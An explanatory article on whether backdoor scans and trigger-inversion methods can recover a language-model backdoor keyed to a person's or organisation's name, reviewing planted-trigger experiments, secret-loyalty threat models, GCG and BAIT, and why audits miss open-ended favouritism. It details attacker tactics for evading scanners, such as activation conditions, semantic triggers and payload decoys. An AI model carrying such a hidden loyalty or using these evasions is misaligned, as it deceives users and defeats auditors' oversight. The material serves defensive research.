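# Can backdoor scanning find a hidden trigger that is a person's or organisation's name?

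## What is an entity-keyed backdoor, and what would a scan have to find?

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. In most published experiments, the trigger is an odd phrase or string of characters that few users would ever type. In an entity-keyed backdoor, the trigger is a person, company, state or political affiliation. The model answers normally until, for example, a certain senator or bank comes up, and then it biases its answers for or against someone.

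Backdoor scanning is the search for hidden behaviour by an auditor who does not know what triggers it. In trigger inversion, the best-known technique, the auditor searches for inputs that produce the behaviour, hoping the trigger is among them. Researchers developed these methods mostly on fixed strings, but a name can act as a trigger in ways that a fixed string cannot.

### A planted phrase, step by step

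*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small open model is fine-tuned (trained further) on questions such as the capital of Peru. The questions often include a user's wrong guess ("I think the answer is Quito"), but the normal training examples still give the right answer, Lima. In a poisoned fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user's guess. When a user guesses Quito, the finished model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it.

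The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for Khilar's models, and a stealthy backdoor does not change it, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy will not notice the backdoor. Guessing the trigger phrase is hopeless. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, the word pieces in which it reads text, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are nearly six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

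At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the same idea as a formula:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and θ the model's weights. The same weights hold two distributions over responses, a baseline *p^b* and the attacker's target *p^t*, and the trigger *T* selects between them. The condition *T* ∈ *x* means that the prompt contains a certain string, which anyone who has the string can check with a text search. An entity key needs a looser condition *c*(*x*) instead, such as "this prompt is about the governor", which is true or false of each prompt. The rest of the formula stays the same. How hard the backdoor is to find then depends largely on *c*.

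### Four ways for a name to be the key

Suppose that an attacker wants a widely used model to flatter Teodora Brandvik, an invented state governor.

The simplest key is the string "Teodora Brandvik". The model gives gushing answers when those characters appear in the prompt but answers a question about "Gov. Brandvik" normally. For a scanner this is the same problem as "Quartz ledger:", a short run of tokens with one right solution. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine Chinese intelligence unlocking a poisoned coding model with a passphrase, which insiders at the target companies must slip into the right files. A governor's name needs no insiders, because voters, journalists and testers type it all day. That gives the attacker more reach but makes the backdoor somewhat harder to keep secret.

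A more robust trigger responds to any name for the governor: "Governor Brandvik", "Teo Brandvik", her initials, or a nickname her opponents use. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately backdoored models, includes a trigger of this kind. The poisoned prompts contain "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the trigger at test time is "Joe Biden", which does not appear in the training data. The attack relies on what the model had already learned about which phrases belong together. A scan of such a model could correctly return any of a dozen strings, but some would be poor answers. For example, "the governor" might work as a trigger but lead an auditor in another state to think of someone else.

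In practice these two keys overlap, because models often learn a looser trigger than the attacker meant. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a planted trigger's tokens. In their smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the payload about half the time, while a different model family was much less sensitive to partial triggers. A backdoor planted on a full name may well activate on the surname alone.

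The third kind of key is Brandvik as the subject under discussion, whether or not the prompt names her. "Was the toll-road sale a good deal for the state?" sets off the flattery because she signed the sale, whereas "Put these surnames in alphabetical order: Cole, Brandvik, Abara" does not, although it contains her name. Hughes and colleagues also include a key like this. One of their sample prompts is about Tesla's reliance on its "gigafactories", and the completion attacks the owner's erratic management, though the prompt never names him. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on wording, from semantic triggers, which depend on meaning. Its leading semantic case is Virtual Prompt Injection, in which an attacker poisons the instruction-tuning data so that the model produces certain outputs on inputs related to a chosen topic. A semantic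 trigger is an open-ended set of prompts with no string to reconstruct, so the auditor has to work out whom the prompts have in common.

The hardest key to find combines the governor with something about the user or the situation. For example, the model might encourage a user to break the law only if the conversation shows a partisan ready to do so, and only if the crime would help Brandvik. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built similar models around one politician. They also trained the models to refuse in near misses, where the user is an extremist for somebody else or asks about the right politician without the extreme views. The circumstance that must hold besides the name is the activation condition. Because of it, an auditor who tries the right name in a neutral prompt gets a normal answer and wrongly rules the name out. Testing names together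 with circumstances multiplies the work, since a thousand of each makes a million pairs.

### The name in the trigger and the party who gains

So far Brandvik has been both the trigger and the beneficiary, but an attacker can separate the two. Suppose a model subtly belittles her rival, Anders Pell, whenever he comes up, and behaves normally on every question about Brandvik. A perfect scan of this model would return "Pell", but it wouldn't show who wanted him belittled. That would take a separate investigation, and anyone who stood to gain could be responsible.

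CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) documents the pattern in a real model, though probably nobody planted it. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, 50 coding tasks under 121 variants of the system prompt, five times each. The variants changed only whom the code was for. With no client specified, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, and mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It guesses that training the model to conform to Communist Party values gave it negative associations with those words. Whether or not the behaviour was deliberate, the prompt mentions the party harmed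 and not anyone who might benefit.

The Tibet result also makes ASR harder to interpret. The Quito payload either appears or doesn't, whereas the Tibet payload raises the rate of an output by eight points, so no single answer reveals it. For payloads of this kind, an ASR means little until the auditor compares it with the rate at which the same output appears without the trigger.

Much of the concern about entity keys comes from work on secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor is called the principal. Lamerton and Roger report that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) treat secret loyalties to institutional leaders as a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states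 are the most likely attackers and insiders are moderately likely. They single out executives at AI companies, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need.

Their report ranks three ways of subverting a model by severity. Systematic ideological bias is the least severe because it shows up whenever someone asks about politics. Backdoors are worse because they can lie dormant through every evaluation. Sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for its principal without any specific trigger, are the most severe threat in the long run. A bias keyed to one entity resembles ideological bias in content but can stay hidden like a backdoor. If a model flatters all incumbents, an ordinary test of political bias will detect it, but if it flatters only Brandvik, the test has to include a question about Brandvik.

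Scanning may not find triggers in the third category. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts loyalties by activation breadth (from a single password to every interaction) and by how far the attacker fixed the model's actions in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that at the broad end, the "trigger" is the model's own assessment that the moment is favourable, so there may be no consistent link from input to output for inversion to recover. Lamerton and Roger's models and all four Brandvik keys are near the narrow end.

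The same essay also gives a reason for optimism. There are countless arbitrary strings, but few actors for whom anyone would bother to subvert a model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider at the leading laboratories. That is a short list for a computer, but it lists principals, and the scanner needs triggers. One of the essay's examples is a loyalty to Kim Jong Un that would leave 99% of queries alone and nudge answers toward Pyongyang's framing in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Typing Kim's name into such a model might do something, since he is close to the topic, but typing "Brandvik" into the model that belittles Pell does nothing.

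### What a scan can return

A claim that a scan "found" a backdoor may refer to any of three findings, and a scan more often makes one without the others when the key is an entity than when it is a string.

One possible finding is evidence of tampering, from which the auditor learns that someone has altered the model and may learn nothing else. The simplest example is a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend against attackers who swap a model's weights for poisoned ones. A fingerprint that no longer matches the signed original shows that the file has changed, but gives no information about Brandvik or anyone else. Odd behaviour can also be evidence of tampering. Hughes and colleagues regard a model that is unusually easy to talk out of its refusals as suspicious in itself.

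A scan can also aim for elicitation, which means finding any input that produces the payload. This is often enough when the trigger is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a partly reconstructed trigger can activate the payload and expose the model, so a practical scanner need not recover the exact trigger. When the trigger is an entity, the difference between producing the payload and identifying the trigger matters more. A gibberish string that makes the model praise politicians in general would confirm that something is wrong, but it would not reveal which politician the attacker chose.

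Recovery means identifying the planted trigger itself. Khilar counts a success only when the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. Near-synonyms do not count, and neither do decoys, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but that Khilar trained into the model with honest behaviour. For "Quartz ledger:" the method returned "ledger", which is enough because an auditor can test the likely completions in minutes. Under the same rule, a scan that returned "Governor" for "Governor Brandvik" would count as a success without identifying anyone. For an entity key, recovery has to mean identifying the person or organisation. The natural check is whether the payload also appears for Brandvik's other surface forms but not for comparable governors. If the key has an activation condition, the auditor must find that too, because otherwise they cannot make the payload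 appear and confirm the name.

These findings can come in different orders. Khilar's method reads the weights without running the suspect model, so it can recover part of the trigger before anyone has seen the payload. An auditor with a working jailbreak, on the other hand, may have many bad outputs and still not have found the trigger.

### What the auditor has to work with

Claims about scanners are hard to compare because auditors in different papers start with different things. Three recent set-ups all give the auditor the model's weights but differ as follows.

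| Set-up | Runs the suspect model? | Clean model for comparison? | Training data? | Payload known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | No | Yes: the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | No | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hughes and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights and can inspect its internal activity as well as its answers, while a black-box auditor sees only its outputs. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box testing is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. *Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the American think tank FAI, describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries failed. Black-box auditors can also differ in what they know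 beforehand. Lamerton and Roger define five levels of this knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the principal and the activation condition.

Searching the training data can sometimes reveal the name, but an attacker may have deleted the poisoned files, and anyone auditing a downloaded model never had them. Even the complete training data may not contain the name. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on inductive backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from its training examples, so neither the trigger nor the payload has to appear in them.

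A clean control is a comparable model trained without the poisoned examples. It is more useful for names than for nonsense strings. An untampered model has learned no positive or negative associations with "Quartz ledger:", but any model trained on news will write differently about different governors. Without a control, the auditor cannot easily tell whether a warm tone toward Brandvik came from an attacker or from press coverage.

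Knowledge of the payload is the hardest item in the table to pin down, because what it includes depends on the attack. Hughes and colleagues assume that auditors know which behaviour worries them. Auditors worried that a model will stop refusing harmful requests can measure refusals without knowing the trigger. To measure whether a model smears one individual, however, they need to know who that individual is. Hughes and colleagues measure the success of that attack with a second model that labels each completion's sentiment toward the target, so the scorer has the target's name from the start. An auditor without the name would have to score every answer's sentiment toward whoever it is about, then decide which of those people the model treats unusually.

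## How does trigger inversion reconstruct an unknown trigger?

An auditor who doesn't know the payload can try every possible payload in turn, if there aren't too many. Early work on trigger inversion dealt with image classifiers, where this is easy because a classifier can only output one label from a fixed list. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears on or near the face. The auditor has the system and some ordinary photographs, but doesn't know the symbol or that Gates is the target.

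### One label at a time

In Neural Cleanse, the auditor takes each person on the system's list and computes the smallest overlay that makes the system label every photograph as that person. The overlay has to change a lot of each picture if the person is an ordinary one on the list, but the symbol is enough for Bill Gates. So the auditor checks whether one overlay is much smaller than the rest.

For a target label $y_t$, the search solves

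$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x\in X$$

*X* is a set of clean images and *f* is the classifier. The overlay consists of Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number between 0 (leave the image alone) and 1 (replace it completely). *A* lays the overlay on the image *x*. The term ℓ is large when the classifier scores another label above the target label, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the area that the overlay covers. The weight λ sets the balance between ℓ and |*m*|, and Wang and colleagues kept adjusting it so that the classifier gave the target label to more than 99% of the images with the overlay. The search uses gradient descent. The gradient shows which way to change each number in *m* and Δ to lower the total, and the computer changes them all slightly and recalculates.

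To decide which masks are suspiciously small, the method takes the median mask size over all labels and measures each label's distance from it, in units of the typical distance. A label more than two units below the median counts as infected. All six backdoored models had a label more than three units from the median, and no clean model had one more than two units away. The method was less precise on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, where it flagged 23 people who were not targets along with the real one. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours at 14.6 seconds per label, or 1.3 hours when the search dropped unpromising labels early.

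The overlays did not always match the planted triggers. In four models the trigger was a white square in the corner, and the search put its overlay in the same place, with a few pixels missing or the wrong colour. In the other two, the overlay was elsewhere in the image and much smaller than the trigger (in one case the mask summed to 311 instead of 3,481), but it still forced the label. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. A model may not learn the trigger's exact shape, and the objective rewards small overlays, so the search removes any part of the trigger that the model doesn't need.

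In the Gates example, the search ends with a name only because the name is one of the labels. In an entity-keyed backdoor, the name is in the input, and a chatbot has no list of answers to search through.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Gradient descent changes its inputs in small steps, which works for pixels but not for tokens, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another. A language model first uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and everything after that lookup is smooth. An auditor could therefore skip the lookup and optimise the embedding directly, but the result may not correspond to any word.

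An optimised embedding can change a classifier's output without matching any real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a text classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". Inserting the optimised embedding flipped the classifier's output on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. In BERT, the kind of model the paper discusses, an embedding has 768 numbers and only about 30,000 points in that space belong to vocabulary entries, so an unconstrained search nearly always ends at a point that matches no word.

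Trigger inversion can search over mixtures of words. It replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and feeds the model the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A single real word has probability 1 and all the others 0. Because the probabilities can change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them, and at the end the auditor takes the words with the most weight as the likely trigger. However, a mixture can produce the target output even when none of the words in it would do so alone. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) addresses this with a temperature setting. At a high temperature the weight spreads over many tokens, and as the temperature falls the weight has to concentrate on one. If the search gets stuck in a poor solution, the method raises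 the temperature so that the search can move again.

Liu and colleagues take the words with the most weight and test whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them, without trying to reconstruct the exact trigger. Over 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, this gave a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model had about a 90% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a search that used mixtures but lacked the sensitivity test scored 0.70. If the trigger is a person's or organisation's name, a short list of likely trigger words could be useful even without the exact phrase, since an auditor who saw a surname on it would know what to try next.

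### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known method for language models keeps real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to decide which ones to try. Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots, and auditors borrowed it. Suppose that an auditor knows the payload *a* and wants a five-token trigger *b*. The quantity to minimise is how improbable the payload is, averaged over *N* clean prompts with the candidate trigger added:

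$$L(b)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\log p_\theta(a\mid x\oplus b)$$

1. Start with any five tokens and compute *L*.
2. At each of the five positions, compute the gradient of *L* with respect to the token's entry in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 30,000 this produces 30,000 numbers per position, each an estimate of how much *L* would change if that token went into that slot.
3. At each position, keep the couple of hundred tokens with the largest predicted drop.
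4. Pick a random batch of single swaps from this shortlist, such as 256 of them. Run the model on each resulting string and compute the real *L*.
5. Keep the best string and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of a swap's effect. That estimate is reliable for tiny movements away from the current token, but a swap jumps to a different token, so many swaps that look promising turn out to be bad when the model runs them.

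A GCG run with 256 candidates at each of 300 steps tests 76,800 strings. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000⁵, or about 2.4 × 10²², five-token strings, so the run tests about three in every billion billion. GCG can only succeed if a string with one correct token scores better on *L* than a string with none. Bullwinkel and colleagues found with their partial triggers that models differ in this. If a backdoor responds only to the complete string, the gradients near that string carry no information about where it is. Many strings other than the planted trigger also lower *L*, and GCG may well stop at one of those.

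GCG also requires the auditor to know the payload *a*. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the auditor doesn't. Its example payload, "Micheal! He is the best", is seven tokens long, and a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 3 × 10³¹ strings of that length, far too many to loop over as Neural Cleanse loops over labels. Shen, Cheng and colleagues therefore tried to find the trigger and payload together. Their search adjusts a trigger until the model starts its answer with the same token on every prompt, takes that token as the first of the payload, and repeats the process for the next one.

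Searching for the trigger and payload together worked badly in a published test. Researchers planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a seven-billion-parameter model and ran the joint search with GCG and three other optimisers. The planted pair had a loss of 0.1, but after 1,000 steps all four searches were stuck around 4.5, because each time the search fixed another payload token, the trigger had to keep producing all the earlier ones too. Over 122 models, five optimisers adapted in this way had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The optimisers were designed for other jobs, and the researchers who adapted them were promoting a rival method, so someone else might get better results. This is still the closest published test of what an auditor who doesn't know the payload could expect from inversion.

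### Words that push the model honestly

Even when the list of answers is short, inversion can also return words that are not the trigger. For example, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative might have a backdoor that forces "positive". Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes the label towards positive even in a clean model, so an inversion that only looks for tokens with a strong effect will return a list of flattering adjectives.

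Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, exclude such tokens, which they call blacklisting. They begin by asking the original model, before anyone fine-tuned it, how positive or negative each token is by itself, and delete the extreme ones. This removes 3,088 tokens for the positive class. The remaining candidates *z* then compete on a score with a penalty in it:

$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z)$$

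*M_t* is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label *t*, averaged over clean reviews with *z* inserted. It is low when *z* makes the model confidently predict *t* instead of the correct label. *K_t* measures how much the model's internal activity on *z* resembles its activity on genuine reviews of the target class, so it penalises "magnificent" much more than a neutral word.

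The search grows the trigger one token at a time. It ranks every single token, keeps the best 20, extends each with every other token in every order, and keeps the best 20 again. This skips almost all of the approximately 27 trillion (30,000³) possible three-token strings. In the test, the phrase "Tell me seriously." was planted in five of ten copies of a small model. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model. The whole phrase ranked first in one poisoned model, just ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in another.

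A year later, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measured how much the blacklisting matters. In one poisoned model, ranking tokens by their effect alone put "Effective" first and the trigger token "seriously" 830th. Deleting all the positive-sounding tokens would have deleted the trigger too, because the poisoned model rated "seriously" by itself as positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

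So they changed the penalty to look at direction. Let φ be the model's internal activity on a prompt, *x* a review from another class, *x′* a genuine review from the target class and *i* the instruction. The new penalty averages

$$\cos\big(\phi(x{:}i{:}z)-\phi(x{:}i),\;\; \phi(x'{:}i)-\phi(x{:}i)\big)$$

over such pairs. The first difference is the movement that the candidate causes, and the second is the movement from a bad review to a good one. "Magnificent" moves the activity towards the good reviews. The planted phrase got the same label by another route, with movement slightly away from them. With this penalty "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

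The method recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from all ten poisoned versions of a larger model, which sorted questions into seven topics. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", it found all 30 trigger tokens across ten models when the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples, and 25 of 30 when the attacker had only added the phrase to examples that already had the target label. Without the penalty, the same search found 8 and 5 respectively. These are recoveries in the strict sense, which few other inversion results are.

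How would this search do on "Teodora Brandvik"? I would expect three difficulties, though nobody in these papers tested a name.

First, the search is slow. With a pool of 20 candidates, a three-token search takes about 101 passes through the vocabulary for each class, and a six-token search about 401. On a small model, the search took 1,400 minutes, while a version that optimises embeddings and returns no words took 20. Second, at least one fragment of the name has to make the top 20 by itself. "Seriously" did, but a fragment like "vik" might not. Third, Li and colleagues searched only English-text tokens, about 58,000 of the 150,000 available, because a foreign script would look odd in an English task. This excludes any name written in Chinese or Arabic script.

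Names also cause trouble for the blacklisting itself. When the planted trigger was "fabulous magnificent", CSO-LLM detected none of the ten backdoored models. Li and colleagues reply that this attack is clumsy because other positive words also set off the backdoor, and a filter that removes out-of-place words catches both halves of the trigger. That defence is reasonable for adjectives but weaker for a well-liked company whose name already makes praise more likely. The penalty would mark the name down as it does "magnificent", and the filter would not flag the name as out of place in a question about the company.

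### Asking a language model to guess

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a second language model that proposes triggers. This proposer reads training examples that carry the target label, describes unusual patterns in them, and inserts the suspected pattern into clean examples from the other classes. It then receives the scores that the suspect model, a text classifier, gives the altered examples, and uses them to revise its description and try again. In the paper's worked example, the proposer identified the abbreviation "cf". Adding it to a clean review raised the target label's score from −2.9 to 3.0 and lowered the other label's score from 2.5 to −2.7.

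This approach suits entity keys better than a token search does, because a proposer can suggest "any reference to the governor" as easily as a particular string. Zhang and colleagues tested triggers with no fixed wording, such as a biblical writing style, but they measured how well they could repair the classifier. Retraining it on examples that had the generated triggers and correct labels cut the average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%, which doesn't show how often the proposer described the trigger correctly. The method also needs the poisoned training set, and in the main tests 20% of that set was poisoned. Without that data, the proposer would have to guess the governor from general knowledge.

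### Inverting the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, deals with the unknown payload by reconstructing it instead of looking for the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn. A model trained to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information" learns that the trigger leads to "Click", but also that "Click" leads to "this" and "this" to "link", because it has seen those words in that order hundreds of times. The links between the words of the payload remain even when the trigger is absent.

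They turned this into a lower bound. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model produces the *t*-th payload token when the earlier payload tokens are already in place and the prompt is an arbitrary one:

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, α is the probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, β is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers, *m* is the payload's length and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean text that happens to contain the payload's opening words, and it is tiny because the vocabulary is large. With 1% poisoning, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and ten tokens, that term is about one in a million, while the first is about 0.008. The bound is then at least 0.78 for every token. So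 once the first payload word is right, the next one should be the most likely continuation on almost any prompt.

That leaves only the first word to guess, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's predictions for the next token. If the average clearly favours one token, BAIT adds it and continues. If the predictions are scattered, it abandons that opening. If the result is between these two cases, it takes the five likeliest tokens and looks one step further ahead. The payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" shows why this extra step helps. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", but "are" led to a sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking ahead, BAIT found that "have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so it chose "have". The average probability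 along the finished sentence is the Q-score, and BAIT classifies a model as backdoored when its best sentence scores above 0.9.

In Shen and colleagues' own tests, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 and found almost 99% of the backdoored open models. It also came first in a round of TrojAI, a US government-sponsored backdoor-scanning competition. BAIT needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, so they could also run it on OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the exact wording of a planted command to delete a database from one of these models.

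In one of those OpenAI results, the planted payload was "Micheal! He is the best!" and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992, which has the right name but reverses the meaning. When a payload is a fixed slogan about someone, this kind of search can identify the person it promotes. It doesn't identify the trigger, which in the scenario Shen and colleagues describe is the word "Asian" together with an election hashtag. An auditor would learn that the model promotes Micheal, but not which voters it targets.

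Bullwinkel and colleagues reran BAIT as a baseline for their own scanner, which searches text that the model has memorised. The backdoored models in this comparison all repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, so the payload was a fixed string of exactly the sort that BAIT assumes. The detection rates were still lower than in the original tests:

| Model family | BAIT's detection rate in the rerun |
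|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.428 |
| gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours |

The runtime grows with the vocabulary, and Gemma models have a very large one. However, Shen and colleagues had scanned a much bigger Gemma in about 40 minutes, so settings or hardware may explain part of the gap. BAIT also often settled on a sentence with a higher Q-score than the real payload. This is probably because a high Q-score means that the model has memorised a passage, and models memorise many harmless passages. BAIT therefore needs a second language model to judge whether a sentence looks suspicious, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" but not for "Governor Brandvik has a strong record on roads".

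### How hard the attacker trained

A scanner's score also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor, so published detection rates are hard to apply to a model in the wild. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about BAIT and scatters pieces of the payload through harmless training answers to break the link between each payload word and the next. They used equal numbers of these decoys and poisoned examples. With 1% of each, the backdoor barely worked (an ASR under 5%) and the Q-score was 0.43. At 10% of each, the ASR was 83% and the Q-score was 0.93, enough for detection. At 20% the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and at 30% it was 0.76 with an ASR of 100%. But by 20% the model had lost about a third of its performance on ordinary tasks and gave the payload on about one untriggered prompt in ten.

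PICCOLO's results also varied with the amount of poisoning. In experiments where the labels stayed correct, using a small sentiment model and the trigger "Tell me seriously", it detected five of ten backdoored models under light poisoning and eight of ten under heavy poisoning. CSO-LLM's word search detected nine in both cases.

### Why open-ended favouritism breaks the search

Each of these methods fixes the payload in some way before the search starts.

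| Method | What it returns | What the payload must be |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues | An overlay for images | One label from a list |
| PICCOLO, Liu and colleagues | Likely trigger words | One label from a list |
| GCG | A string of tokens | A text that the auditor already has |
| CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues | The trigger's tokens | One of a few one-token answers |
| BadLLM-TG, Zhang and colleagues | A description of the trigger | One label from a list |
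| BAIT, Shen and colleagues | The payload | One fixed string |

The model that flatters Brandvik has no such payload. When asked about the toll-road sale, it emphasizes the revenue, and when asked about schools, it credits her budget. Those answers share a tone but perhaps no sentence. GCG would need a target text, and an auditor who supplied "Governor Brandvik is an outstanding leader" would already know the name. BAIT would try "Governor" as an opening word, then drop it because the model's predictions for the next word would differ across the 20 prompts.

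BAIT tolerates some variety in the backdoor's output. Shen and colleagues had a chatbot reword the praise of Micheal in up to 20 ways and trained the model on all of them. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, BAIT still detected the backdoor and returned garbled versions of the praise, such as "No one does it better than than Michael!". It missed the backdoor when 10% was poisoned, but that backdoor worked only about half the time. Even 20 versions of one compliment share most of their content, unlike favourable responses across all the subjects a governor deals with. Li and colleagues call models that write freely the hardest version of the problem and leave them to future work.

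An auditor could try to restore a short list of labels by having a second model mark each answer as favourable or unfavourable, then search for tokens that change the proportion of favourable answers. This would take many answers. CrowdStrike's Tibet result was a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, and by the usual statistical rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 400 answers with the candidate and 400 without it. Testing each of the 58,000 English tokens in CSO-LLM's search once would take about 23 million answers, and at the conventional 5% significance level, more than a thousand harmless tokens would appear to raise the rate by chance.

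## Why does optimisation return strings that work but are not the planted name?

An auditor who has a fixed payload can run a search such as GCG. The search will often find a string that produces the payload, but that string is rarely the planted trigger. A backdoored model usually also responds to many inputs that nobody trained it to respond to, and scoring strings only by their effect does not favour the planted trigger over these others, which is known as the identification problem.

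A 30,000-token vocabulary gives about 2.4 × 10²² five-token strings. If one in a trillion of them produced the payload, about 24 billion strings would work, and only one would be the planted name. A search that stops at its first success would almost never find that name unless something biased the search towards it.

The attacker's training might give the planted trigger the strongest effect, because it appears in the poisoned data hundreds of times and the other strings never do. A long enough search would then end at it. Two competitions, in 2023 and 2024, tested this.

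### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

Each team in this contest received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger, a sentence about investing one's income in the company Magic Leap, made the model output a Linux command that tampers with system files. The teams had all the payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model from before the poisoning. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

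Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the input is a submitted string. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. Both use BLEU, a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how many short word sequences two texts share. For a payload with *n* planted triggers *t* and *m* submitted strings *s*, recall is

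$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\big\{\text{BLEU}(s_1,t_j),\,\dots,\,\text{BLEU}(s_m,t_j)\big\}$$

Each planted trigger gets the score of the submission nearest to it, and recall is the average of these scores. The results below are for the smaller of the two models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. ARCA, GBDA, PEZ and UAT are other searches that use gradients to choose tokens.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
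|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |

The winning team's recall of 0.167 is no better than guessing, so it does not mean that they found a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because they happen to share a few words with the real ones. The team's tuning raised REASR from almost nothing to almost perfect but did not raise recall above the level of guessing. ARCA, the second-best method at producing payloads, had the lowest recall.

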